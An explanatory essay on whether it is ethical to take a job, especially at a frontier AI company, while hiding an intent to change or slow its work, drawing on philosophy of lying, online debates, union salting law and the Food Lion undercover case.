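# Taking a job to change an organisation from inside while hiding the motive: is it ethical?

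## What is concealed joining, and why do people consider it?

Concealed joining is taking a job to change an organisation's course while hiding that aim from the employer. Trade unions practise a form called salting, in which an organiser takes a job at a non-union firm to organise its workers, often without saying so. Undercover investigators take jobs at farms or care homes to record what goes on there, and some officials who served criminal regimes said afterwards that they had stayed in their posts to weaken the effect of the orders they received. The main present case is artificial intelligence. Some people who believe that the most advanced AI systems could lead to the deaths of a great many people, perhaps everyone, wonder whether they should work for a company that builds such systems, keep quiet about why they came, and slow or steer the work from within.

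Arguments about whether concealed joining is ethical tend to go wrong early because people have different cases in mind. A hypothetical applicant helps to distinguish these cases.

### Mira's application

Mira is an engineer who thinks that the main project of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general AI models) is dangerous. She applies for a job there because she wants to get the project dropped or, failing that, delayed. She is good at her work, and her name, degree and references are all real. The only thing she might hide is her reason for applying. The application could go in four ways.

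In Version A, an example of open joining, she tells the interviewer that she thinks the project is dangerous and that she would be taking the job to change its course.

Version B: nobody asks, and she says nothing. The interviews are about code, she answers the questions put to her, and an offer arrives.

In version C, the interviewer asks why she wants to work there. She replies that AI will matter more than any other technology of her lifetime and that she wants to be where people make the decisions about it. Her answer is true, but she intends the interviewer to hear it as enthusiasm, and he does.

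Version D: the interviewer asks the same question, and she says that she admires the project and wants to help finish it. She lies.

The last three versions are all concealed joining, though the person only stays silent about the motive in B, misleads with a true statement in C, and lies in D.

Once she has the job, she may do it well and argue through normal channels, raising objections in meetings, writing memos, taking her worries to a manager, and accepting the decision when she loses. She may quietly do less than she could while her colleagues assume she is doing her best. Or she may use her position to obstruct the project the company pays her to advance. Some people concerned about AI have publicly urged employees who distrust their company to stay and stop doing good work, and others have replied that such employees should resign.

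Four applications and three kinds of conduct make twelve combinations, and a reader can condemn one and excuse another without contradiction. Suppose Mira lies at the interview and then gives the company five years of excellent work and frank argument. The company has the engineer it wanted, and its complaint is about what she said at the interview. Suppose instead that she states her aim, gets the job anyway, and then slacks. She said nothing false at the interview, but the company can complain that she draws a full salary while holding back effort. It could make much the same complaint about an engineer who was merely lazy.

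Conduct makes the most difference in Version B. Plenty of people take jobs for reasons they never mention, such as the health insurance or a wish to leave their home town, and few employers would feel wronged to learn of it. If Mira says nothing and intends only to argue, she is keeping back an opinion and a hope, but if she intends to obstruct, she is keeping back a plan that no employer would knowingly pay for. Intentions also shift. Mira might arrive meaning only to argue, lose every argument for a year, and gradually start doing less. Her silence at the interview would not have hidden a plan to obstruct, though a manager who found out later would struggle to believe that.

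### Why the question comes up in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent disasters from advanced AI, and many people working on it believe that a handful of companies make the most important decisions. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, much of it rewritten in August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders at the time. Safety researchers inside such a company may have stronger models, more computing power and more information than they would outside. Those who write safety policies can talk to the people who will have to follow them.

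*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a frontier company's safety team, argues that an outsider's finding changes a future AI system only if someone working on that system reads it, thinks it is good enough to change what they are doing, and then uses it. An insider's work has fewer steps to go through, because part of some manager's job is to persuade decision-makers that the team's work matters.

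People disagree about how much a few insiders could achieve. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined an AI company in a great hurry that does not take the danger seriously, with ten employees who do. They have perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing budget and very little political capital, and they keep their jobs by making it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris, who works on safety measures for untrustworthy AI at the research group Redwood, concluded that "ten is much better than zero". Some readers who commented on the essay thought this too hopeful. One argued that almost nothing useful can be done without making somebody else's work harder, which the ten have to avoid. Brookings, the Washington think tank, took a middle position in a commentary. It held that a small number of committed employees can influence how a company develops its models,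 but that the leaders control the budgets and perhaps no single employee could stop a release.

The record is mixed as well. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that the hope of changing a company's priorities from inside is common, but that doing so is "probably far harder than you think". It cites the spring of 2024, when many safety-minded employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leadership. It also describes how staff support brought back OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him in 2023. But that was a large group of employees acting together and in public, unlike a single engineer with a private plan.

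These arguments give Mira a reason to apply but, so far, no reason to hide her motive. People usually hide it because they fear that an employer will turn away a declared opponent. That fear is understandable, but there is little evidence for it. Burleigh (2025), in *Meta's not the only company with a 'do not hire' list*, reported workplace experts as saying that such lists are common, especially in technology, and that being an "activist" can put a person on one, but these lists mainly concern former employees. AI companies do screen the people they hire. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic vets personnel strictly, monitors its staff for insider risk, and warns in its stock-market filing of people who seek jobs there under false identities. These measures are aimed at spies, so they don't prove that the company rejects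 engineers who apply under their real names but hold opinions it dislikes.

A real case close to version A points the other way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Before his first day, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which he wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He added that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with present knowledge. He had shown the text to Anthropic's communications staff beforehand, and the company did not withdraw the job.

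It is unclear how much this should reassure Mira, because her case differs from Carlsmith's. He thinks that Anthropic, on balance, probably does more good than harm, and he does not think it should shut down on its own. He went there to shape the model, whereas Mira wants the main project stopped. He had also published his views for years, so he could hardly have hidden them. An unknown engineer with a more hostile aim cannot count on the same welcome, although she would not necessarily be refused.

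### Worry is not opposition

Many of Carlsmith's new colleagues share his fears, which makes his case less strange. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two colleagues who stayed had confirmed parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. In 2024, however, 80,000 Hours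 noted that while OpenAI, Anthropic and to some extent Google DeepMind had voiced concern about catastrophe, Meta had not.

This matters for what Mira would be concealing. At a company of the worried sort, she could sincerely tell her interviewer that AI might kill everyone and give away almost nothing. The interviewer may believe it too and draw the opposite conclusion, that a careful company should build such AI before a careless one does. Mira would be hiding what she plans to do about her fear. If she mentions only the fear, knowing the interviewer will assume she supports the project, she has in effect chosen version C.

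She may also find that version B is not available. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, in which the company asks them to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it. One applicant recalled also being asked how they would feel if the company one day abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script, so not everybody remembers it that way, and the purpose seems to be to find out who has come for the money. A candidate with a hidden aim will struggle to get through such a conversation by silence alone. The question about the stock is especially awkward for Mira. She could truthfully answer that she would be content, because she hopes the project will be abandoned, and the interviewer would very likely conclude that she would be a model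 employee.

### Three ethical theories and two sorts of effect

Philosophers take three main approaches to a case like Mira's. One is consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. A consequentialist would compare the results of each version of the application with those of the other things Mira could do with her time, and would count a lie against her only to the extent that it made the results worse.

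Deontology is the view that some acts, such as lying, are wrong for reasons other than their results. A deontologist may therefore reject version D even if the lie would make the world safer. Most deontologists agree that results matter, but they think other things matter too.

Virtue ethicists start from character and usually ask what an honest, just and courageous person would do in Mira's place. They will also care about what several years of pretending would do to her.

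These theories can give different answers about the same case, and answering one question may not settle another. In a footnote, Carlsmith writes that working at an organisation that does more harm than good may have good results on the whole, but that whether it is permissible on deontological grounds is a further question. He is discussing taking the job, not concealment, but the same distinction applies to Mira. She might show that her presence would make a disaster less likely and still need to justify hiding her motive to get in.

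First-order effects are the results of one person's act in the case at hand. If Mira persuades her team to run an extra safety test, and the test reveals a fault that makes the company postpone a release, the postponement is a first-order effect of her joining. Second-order effects are the results of the act setting an example, forming a habit or becoming a known practice. One reader of Shlegeris's essay worried that a company might come to see people who fear AI as a constant source of trouble and decide never to hire them. If Mira's conduct helped lead a company to that decision, it would turn away later applicants who share her fear, including those who stated their aims openly.

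## When does silence about one's motives become deception?

In an interview, it is often hard to tell whether an applicant has lied about a motive, misled the interviewer about it or just not mentioned it. Whether a statement is a lie can depend on the question it answers, and silence sometimes counts as an answer.

### Lying, misleading and reticence

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. Under the traditional definition, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A nod in reply to a question is a statement because convention gives it a meaning, but a wig or a fake smile is not. The prisoner in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* lies under this definition even though what he says is true. He tells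 his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing the man is somewhere else, but the comrade is there and they catch him.

Most of the disagreement is about the intention to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagined a student who has cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he has not. The student does not expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean never punishes anyone who does not confess. Carson counts the denial as a lie, although the student is not trying to deceive anybody. In the 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, Carson therefore dropped the intention to deceive from his definition of lying and required instead that the speaker "warrants" the statement, or guarantees its truth, openly or by implication. Some critics reply that the student does mean to deceive, or at least to conceal something. Others ask how the student can guarantee anything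 to a dean who already knows the truth.

The dispute would matter to Mira only in unusual cases. Suppose that on her first day every recruit has to stand up and say how much the mission thrills them, and nobody believes them. If she joins in, she says something she thinks is false but neither deceives anyone nor tries to. She has not lied on the traditional definition, but she probably has on that of another philosopher, Roy Sorensen, for whom lying is just asserting what one does not believe. For Carson, the answer would depend on whether anyone treats such speeches as guaranteed to be true. Version D is much simpler, since she says something she believes is false and wants the interviewer to rely on it. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson argues that every reasonable definition counts a case like that as a lie.

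The idea that speakers guarantee the truth of what they say suits job interviews because it focuses on what the listener may rely on. Lying is then saying something one believes to be false in a setting where such a guarantee is understood. Misleading is deliberately causing a false belief through true statements, selective answers or conduct. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had glandular fever for a fortnight. Her reply is true, but she went out with him last night. Reticence is not volunteering information, without saying or doing anything meant to create a false belief.

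These definitions leave open which settings carry an implicit promise to tell the truth. The Times Higher Education reviewer raised this question about *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said* (2012), in which the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul defined lying along Carson's lines. A witness box clearly carries such a promise. In a job interview, the promise plainly covers an applicant's degree and previous jobs, but less clearly covers her remark that she would love to join the team.

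The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a person can deceive by omission, for instance by letting somebody continue to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the opposing view, that keeping people ignorant is different from making them mistaken. An interviewer who has never wondered about Mira's view of the project is ignorant of it. If he assumes that she supports the project, he is mistaken, and it matters whether she helped cause the mistake.

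*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* describes Ellin's view that withholding information is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion, and that deliberate deception requires wanting that conclusion. Wanting it is too broad a test by itself, because an applicant who has come for the health insurance also hopes the interviewer will assume a more flattering motive. If anything separates Mira from that applicant, it is what the interviewer may reasonably conclude from silence.

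### Four questions at the interview

Suppose first that the interviewer asks Mira why she left her last job. She says that her contract ended, which is true. She is being reticent about her motive for applying, but the question wasn't about that, and she has answered it fully. If she had turned down a renewal so that she could apply here, the same answer would be misleading, because it would give the interviewer a false idea of why she left. If there had been no such contract, the answer would be a lie.

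He then asks why she wants to work there. In version C she replied with a truth about the importance of AI. Suppose she says instead that she could learn a great deal from the engineers and that the pay is good. Both reasons are true and matter to her a little, but she misleads him if she is using them to hide her real motive, because he will take them to be her main reasons. If she added that she had other reasons she would rather keep to herself, she would be reticent instead. The interviewer would know that something was missing and could press her or draw his own conclusions. If she said that the pay was her main reason, she would be lying.

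"Do you support our mission?" is harder to classify. Suppose the company's published mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Mira wants that too, but thinks the way to achieve it is to drop the project. She says yes. If she believes he is asking about the published mission, her answer is true, though misleading if she expects him to take it as support for the project. But if she knows that people at the company use "the mission" to mean building the system, then he has asked whether she supports building it, and her yes is a lie, even if she privately means something else by the word. She could instead say that she shares the aim but has serious doubts about how the company pursues it, which would be candid about her opinion without revealing her plans.

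Finally, he asks whether there is anything else the company should know, so Mira can no longer use the excuse that nobody asked. If she says no or shakes her head, she lies, provided she thinks the company would want to know her aim. She presumably does think so, or she would not be hiding it.

Even saying nothing might be deception. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror, Eric Meza, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated his silence as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. An interview is not a courtroom, but if Mira and her interviewer both understand a pause to mean "no", then by pausing she has answered "no". Saying "I would rather not discuss my opinion of the company's plans" would still be reticence, though she might lose the job for it.

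### What an interviewer may infer

Philosophers call what people convey beyond their literal words implicature, and it depends on listeners assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, holds that listeners have to make this assumption because conversation depends on it. Silence can also carry implicature. A doctor who reviews a patient's scan and does not mention a tumour implies that there isn't one, because doctors are supposed to mention tumours, whereas a stranger on a train who does not mention his criminal record implies nothing to the other passengers. Silence misleads when a convention allows the hearer to infer that the speaker is holding back nothing important, and the speaker relies on that inference.

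Conventions in buying and selling treat a seller's lowest price differently from a defect such as a leaking roof. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, discusses a seller who would take $80,000 for a house but tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price. Whatever one thinks of that statement, Carson knows of no serious argument that sellers do wrong by simply not revealing their lowest price. Carson cites work by J. Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton, who found that people generally tolerate deception about the terms a negotiator would settle for, but not about facts such as the condition of the goods.

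An employee sells future work, so what Mira intends to do in the job affects the quality of what she is selling. She can keep her hopes for the project private, as a seller can with the lowest price they would accept. But a plan to obstruct the project is a defect she has to disclose, like a leaking roof in a house for sale. This holds regardless of any further duties in the employment contract.

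There is little direct evidence on whether hiring has a convention of disclosure. *Lie to me, but at least don't bullshit* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that interviewers assume even a truthful answer is exaggerated in the applicant's favour. This is one person's experience, though many readers will recognise it. If it is right, some false enthusiasm at interviews deceives hardly anyone, because interviewers already discount it.

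However, interviewers discount only the strength of an applicant's enthusiasm. An interviewer who hears that an applicant is passionate about the project may conclude that the applicant is fairly interested, or needs a job, but will not conclude that the applicant wants the project dropped. Hardly any applicants want that, so most interviewers would not think to ask. The convention is probably that applicants may keep their reasons private but imply, by applying, that they intend to do the job. Mira's silence in version B would therefore mislead if she intended to obstruct, but probably not if she intended only to argue.

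Albert Carr would have given her more leeway. His 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", compared business to poker. He argued that executives sometimes have to deceive, by misstatement, concealment or exaggeration, and that those who refuse put themselves at a heavy disadvantage. The comparison is meant to show that this is nothing to be ashamed of. As the Theology of Work Project summarises the argument, everyone knows the rules, so a bluff is not really deception. On this view, an interviewer who took Mira's enthusiasm at face value would have played the game badly.

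Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, denies that business is a game. Kirkpatrick argues that a poker player wins what somebody else loses, whereas a successful negotiation leaves both sides better off, and that salespeople who bluff their customers have to keep finding new ones. Carson points out that poker players bluff mainly by raising the stakes and keeping a straight face, while bluffing in business often means saying something false. Carson thinks it is usually permissible to misstate one's bargaining position, but only with good reason to believe that the other side is doing the same. It is usually wrong to do so against an honest opponent.

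If the company oversells itself to recruits, that might excuse Mira for overselling her keenness in return, but it would not excuse her for hiding a plan to stop the project, which is a different kind of deception. *Of Dice and Men* makes a related criticism of Carr, who treats poker and games in general as the same, though only some games involve bluffing. Even poker players agree only to be bluffed about cards, not to play with someone who joined to get the game shut down.

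Fritz Allhoff later tried to defend bluffing without comparing it to poker. He argued that bluffing in negotiations is permissible because all rational negotiators should endorse it. Varelius (2006) found Allhoff's arguments implausible. Even if they succeed, they do little to help Mira, since a rational employer might accept that applicants won't reveal the salary they would settle for, but would hardly endorse their hiding plans to obstruct the work.

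### Is misleading better than lying?

Many people in Mira's position would rather give the answer in version C than the one in version D, and would feel more honest for it. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, thinks this preference is a mistake because, other things being equal, misleading somebody is no better than lying to them. In Saul's view, outside certain special settings, a person who feels a need to deceive might as well lie. Saul's book describes a dying woman who asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, in good health, but knows that he has since been killed. The doctor can say that the son is fine, or that he was fine yesterday. Either way, the woman dies believing that her son is alive, because the doctor chose words that would make her believe it.

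Saul and Webber both reject the view that a misled person shares the blame because she drew the false conclusion herself. The interviewer in version C was not careless, since listeners must assume, as he did, that an answer is meant to inform them. Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, goes further and argues that lying is generally better than misleading, because a liar needs us only to accept what they say, while a misleader also takes advantage of our willingness to work out what they mean.

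Webber defends the common preference for misleading over lying by comparing how much credibility people lose when they are caught. People caught lying lose credibility in both what they assert and what they imply, because nobody can trust the hints of a person whose plain statements are unreliable. People caught misleading lose credibility only in what they imply. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes. Howard would not answer yes or no. Viewers could see that he was trying to give a false impression but was unwilling to tell a direct lie to do it, so people could still learn something from him by asking a simple question, as Paxman did.

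This matters to someone who takes a job in order to warn people. Suppose that after two years Mira's colleagues discover why she came, and that in the same week she reports a dangerous fault in the model. If she got the job with version C, they have reason to distrust what she implies and to ask her directly about the fault, but they can still use her answers. If she got it with version D, they may wonder whether there is a fault at all. Angry colleagues may not stop to distinguish what she said from what she implied, though. Nor does the truth of her words help the interviewer, who still hired someone he would have turned away. Saul seems right about the wrong done to the interviewer, and Webber about the damage to everyone who has to rely on Mira later. Webber does not claim that credibility is the only reason to reproach a deceiver.

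Hazlett's *Truthfulness without Truth* gives a different reason for thinking that lies are special. In its example, a nervous tennis player will play terribly unless she believes, falsely, that she and her opponent are evenly matched, so a friend tells her that they are. The false belief does her good, yet the friend would have preferred to give her confidence without lying. Hazlett concludes that a lie is bad because the liar gives their word falsely, as in a promise they don't intend to keep, and not because it produces a false belief. This badness remains even when the lie is justified. If Hazlett is right, version D has something wrong with it that version C does not, though version C might still be as bad overall.

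Applicants sometimes mix truth and falsehood. Asked about the project, Mira might say that she finds it exciting, which is half true, that she has followed it for years, which is true, and that she can't wait to get started, which is true for reasons she keeps to herself. *Lie to me, but at least don't bullshit* argues that this kind of mixture is the most toxic form of dishonesty, worse than a plain lie. Liars who keep track of their lies still know what is true and can tell the truth later. People who habitually mix truth and falsehood convince themselves in order to sound sincere, and eventually nobody can trust them even when they mean to be honest, because they no longer know whether what they say is true.

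Webber, by contrast, ranks bullshit between misleading and lying, but the two writers are not quite discussing the same thing. Webber's core case of bullshit is saying something one neither believes nor disbelieves. The post is about mixing known falsehoods with truths, and some of those falsehoods would also be lies by Webber's standard. The post's evidence is mostly introspection, and its author admits that people differ. One commenter, who had resolved as a child never to lie, reported becoming very good at half-truths and omissions as a result.

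### Meta-honesty and the right not to answer

That childhood resolution is close to a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, had long followed, which was never to say anything literally false. In *Meta-Honesty*, he explains why this rule cannot be the whole of honesty. He would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, and he thinks most extremely honest people would too. He also noticed seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Those experiments concerned deception meant to help the listener, which Mira's is not, but they suggest that her silence may seem much more honourable to her than to the interviewer.

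Yudkowsky's alternative is to lie only where an unusually honest person would, and always to answer frankly and truthfully when asked in what circumstances one would lie. He insists that admitting to this policy is not enough to make lying acceptable. A person who follows the code must be willing to defend every exception in public.

The rule against literal falsehood would forbid version D and allow version C. To meet the stricter standard of meta-honesty, Mira would have to be ready to say publicly that a very honest person in her position should lie, or mislead, to get a job at an AI company. She might sincerely believe this, but an employer who read her statement would know not to trust her interview, so following the code openly would remove most of the benefit of concealment. It is also not obvious that Yudkowsky would grant the exception. He says that if he had robbed a bank during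 a mental breakdown, he might hide it from the public, but he would have to tell people with whom he had mutually beneficial dealings if his trustworthiness mattered directly to them. An employer is normally such a person. Mira could reply that dealing with a company that endangers everyone is not mutually beneficial, but she would need to show that, and she would be asking the company to pay her at the same time.

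She can also decline to answer a whole class of questions. Yudkowsky calls this Glomarization, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA would neither confirm nor deny anything about. A navy that never says which of its submarines carry nuclear weapons gives nothing away when it refuses to discuss one of them. She has to refuse whether or not she has something to hide, and the listener has to know that this is her habit. Yudkowsky thinks this works for a few well-understood subjects but fails as a general habit, because almost any ordinary question could touch on something that one might, in other circumstances, want to conceal.

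Suppose that a thousand people apply and ten of them secretly oppose the project. All ten decline to discuss their motives. If only ten of the other 990 also decline, half of those who refuse are opponents, and the interviewer would be right to worry. If 490 of the others decline, opponents make up 2 per cent of those who refuse, not far above the 1 per cent among all applicants. Mira cannot make refusal common by herself. At a company like Anthropic, with its culture interviews, most people presumably answer, and someone who refuses will stand out.

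She would do better to decline only a narrower class of questions that enthusiasts might also decline, such as what she thinks of any employer's strategy. To do this honestly, she would have to refuse just as firmly at a company whose plans she admired, even though a warm answer would help her there. She also could not use a smile or a remark to suggest that she was really a supporter. An interviewer who heard her refuse could still hire her, but he would know that she had chosen not to tell him something.

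## What does a person promise by accepting a job?

If Mira gets the job, her manager and colleagues will rely on what she told the interviewer and on assumptions about how she means to work, most of them unspoken. In 2026, writers on LessWrong argued about how much such assumptions bind an employee who thinks the employer is doing wrong.

### A call to stop doing good work

The argument began with *OpenAI employees*, a post by a critic who was angry that OpenAI had agreed to military work that Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. Other people were writing that week that OpenAI's staff had a moral duty to resign. The critic instead asked them to stay and stop doing their jobs well. The critic thought they had little to lose, because an engineer with OpenAI on their CV could easily find another job if the company eventually fired them.

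One reader voted the post down "for advocating dishonesty". The author replied that slowing OpenAI was in everyone's interest, including its employees'. Another commenter called this self-deception and said that every contract has a hidden clause: "I am not trying to screw you over with this agreement". People who do not accept the clause are too much trouble to deal with, because the other side has to keep checking on them. Employees who take OpenAI's money while trying to slow the company down would be breaking the clause with the person who hired them, and daily with the colleagues who think they are all on the same team.

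One commenter replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay, and do not agree to pursue the employer's interests or whatever the chief executive thinks those are. The commenter did work in an employer's interests, but out of pride in the work, a wish to be useful, and a promise to a manager that a particular project would be finished that week. On this view, people write contracts to state their obligations so that they don't have to depend on implicit trust, and signing one adds little to the weak expectations people already have of each other.

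The two sides also disagreed about companies with a mission. SpaceX talks to recruits about going to Mars, and Stripe, the payments company, about increasing "the GDP of the internet". The defender of the hidden clause thought that an engineer who joins such a company has implicitly agreed to more than a waiter has. The other commenter thought that companies select for belief in these visions and try to instil it, and perhaps require it of executives, but that an ordinary engineer doesn't have to share it. Most AI engineers probably work for the money. Even one who believed in OpenAI's stated mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, would not have to accept Sam Altman's idea of how to achieve it.

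Neither side needed to settle this, because the hidden clause does not mention belief. An engineer who came for the salary and finds the talk of mission silly still keeps it by writing good code. Trying to make the project fail breaks it, even if the engineer follows the written terms exactly.

The weak point in the reply is the phrase "certain work". An electrician's employer can list the sockets to wire and check them afterwards, but a company pays a research engineer for judgement, and no contract lists what she should notice, suggest or worry about. The written terms of a job like Mira's cover very little of the work, so the company has to rely on good faith for the rest. The claim that contracts make obligations explicit is therefore least true of the people the post addressed.

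The clause can also be read too broadly. Suppose Mira persuades the company's leaders in a meeting to drop the project. The company may lose years of work and its lead over its rivals, but she has not betrayed anyone, because the leaders heard her case and made the decision themselves. The clause rules out only using the job to secretly bring about something the employer would have refused if asked.

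Some commenters compared the post's advice to a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which staff do exactly what their contracts require and no more. One thought this was probably justified if the employer is evil, because it requires no outright lies. The commenter distinguished it from deliberate damage, which is much harder to defend. But unions normally announce a work-to-rule, so the employer knows why output has fallen and can negotiate. An engineer who does it privately lets everyone keep believing that the engineer is doing their best.

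The post's other answer is that OpenAI broke its own promises first. That might excuse an employee for breaking the clause, but it is no reason to doubt that the clause exists. A commenter responded to the complaint that doing harmful work for pay also wrongs people. Employees would face a hard choice between benevolence and trustworthiness if they had no honourable way out, the commenter said, but they can resign. Mira can avoid the choice even more easily by not applying.

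### A close call

One commenter in the thread, who had regarded OpenAI as destructive since the 2023 struggle between Altman and the board, had considered doing roughly what Mira is considering. The idea was to take a job there and deliberately do it badly, which would have kept the letter of an agreement but not its spirit. The commenter judged this narrowly acceptable ethically, but gave up the idea because the sacrifice was certain and the benefit only likely. The commenter might have decided differently with more confidence that it would do good.

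The same person ruled out turning against an employer after joining in good faith, unless the fate of the world was at stake and the evidence was much stronger. Most people would probably expect planning to work badly from the start to be judged more harshly, because it means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. An engineer who joins honestly and later discovers something terrible can at least say that the facts changed.

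The commenter's first reason was that betraying one employer would damage other people's trust. If it became known, everyone else the commenter dealt with would wonder who was next, even after years of fair dealing. Someone who takes a job under false pretences also invites mistrust, but of a simpler kind. Others only have to decide whether that person is an honest partner or a very good actor, not whether a half-committed partner might change sides later.

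Imagine two engineers, Ana and Ben. Ana joins an AI company sincerely, works well for four years, decides that the project could kill everyone, and spends her fifth year quietly holding it back. Ben intended to hold it back from the day he applied. Both are found out, and both then apply to keep the accounts of a small charity. The charity can ask Ana why she began holding the project back, and her answer is fairly reassuring because the charity's work poses no such danger. It has much less reason to trust Ben's answers, because he got his last job by saying the right thing at an interview. He may be sincere this time or hiding another motive, and the charity has no good way of telling which.

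People who already know Ana see the comparison differently. She earned their trust through years of honest work, then used it against them. The commenter is right to object to this as a separate wrong. But Ben's colleagues trusted him too, and he deceived them for longer.

The commenter's second reason, which is more persuasive, concerned their own mind. Somebody who has reversed one sincere commitment knows that they could do it again, and may hold back from every later one. A promise is useful to the person who makes it partly because it settles the matter, and Ana can no longer be sure that hers do. Ben may still believe that he keeps every promise he sincerely makes, because he has only shown that he is willing to make insincere ones.

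Finally, the commenter cited their own post, *Lie to me, but at least don't bullshit*, in which they claim that deliberate liars still know what is true. In the post, they recall that their high school vice-principal required weekly essays about charitable work. He was furious when the commenter wrote a polite and honest one explaining why the programme had failed. That night the commenter wrote another without "a single word" they believed in, and found it easy because the vice-principal was no longer somebody to reason with. The commenter thinks this reflects well on their honesty and, they expect, badly on the rest of their moral character.

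So the preference for joining falsely over turning may partly reflect which deception this person finds easier. The commenter's lie to the vice-principal is also a poor model for Mira. The commenter, then a pupil, had tried telling the truth and got into trouble for it, whereas Mira's interviewer has done nothing to her. To lie to him as cleanly, she would have to write off him, her future manager and her whole team before she had met them, because of what she thinks of the company's leaders.

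Mira fares worst in the ranking if she arrives intending only to argue but gradually does less. She would have begun more honestly than Ben, yet become the half-committed colleague whom the commenter thinks nobody could trust. But she has a remedy that Ben lacks. When she notices what is happening, she can leave or tell her manager that she no longer wants the project to succeed, and she will have made her original promise sincerely and kept it.

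### Union organisers on the payroll

American courts have had to decide what employers may expect from workers with a hidden purpose. The leading case on salting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Town & Country Electric, Inc.* (1995). Town & Country, a non-union contractor, advertised through an employment agency for licensed electricians in Minnesota. Eleven union members applied, two of them professional union staff. The company refused to interview ten of them, and the agency hired the eleventh, who lost the job after a few days.

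The applicants complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on union organising. They intended to organise the company if it hired them, and the union would have paid them for doing so. An appeals court held that such people were not "employees" under the National Labor Relations Act, so the Act did not protect them from anti-union discrimination. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

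Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion relied partly on the wording of the Act, which covers "any employee" and does not list paid organisers among its exceptions. The company argued that such a worker really serves the union, but Breyer reasoned that someone wiring sockets or laying cable is under the company's control while doing that work, whoever else is paying. He borrowed an example from the legal scholar Warren Seavey, in which a city detective takes a job as a waiter and searches a customer's pockets while serving the meal. Serving the meal is work for the restaurant, and searching the pockets is work for the city.

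Town & Country warned that salts might quit at a bad moment, disparage the company or even sabotage its work. The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence of such disloyalty in the case, and thought the argument would also exclude people who are clearly employees. An unpaid enthusiast or a disgruntled worker might do any of these things, and anyone who found a better job might quit at a bad moment. A company that fears sudden departures can offer fixed-term contracts or negotiate a notice period. If a worker breaks the law, it can discipline or dismiss the worker, complain to the National Labor Relations Board or call the police.

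The labour board later narrowed the protection in *Toering Electric* (2007), holding that the Act protects an applicant only if they have a genuine interest in working for the employer. Someone who applies just to provoke a refusal and bring a complaint does not qualify. In July 2025 the board's acting general counsel, William Cowen, issued a memo on how its regional offices should handle salting cases under that test. The interest has to be in doing the job, so an organiser who takes the job and intends to do it can meet the test while also hoping to change the company.

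### Reporters in the meat department

Salts may keep quiet about their purpose without lying, but the reporters in the Fourth Circuit case *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.* (1999) told many lies. In 1992 the television network ABC heard that Food Lion, a supermarket chain, was selling old meat as fresh. Two reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, applied for jobs there with false identities, references and addresses, and did not mention that they worked for ABC. Barnett spent two weeks at a deli counter in South Carolina, and Dale spent one week as a trainee meat wrapper in North Carolina. They recorded about 45 hours of video with hidden cameras, and ABC broadcast some of it.

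Food Lion sued over how the reporters had got their footage, not for libel, so the truth of the broadcast was not at issue. A jury awarded $1,400 for fraud, one dollar each for disloyalty and trespass, and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive damages excessive, and Food Lion agreed to reduce them to $315,000. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then threw out the fraud verdict and the punitive damages with it, which left Food Lion with the two dollars for disloyalty and trespass.

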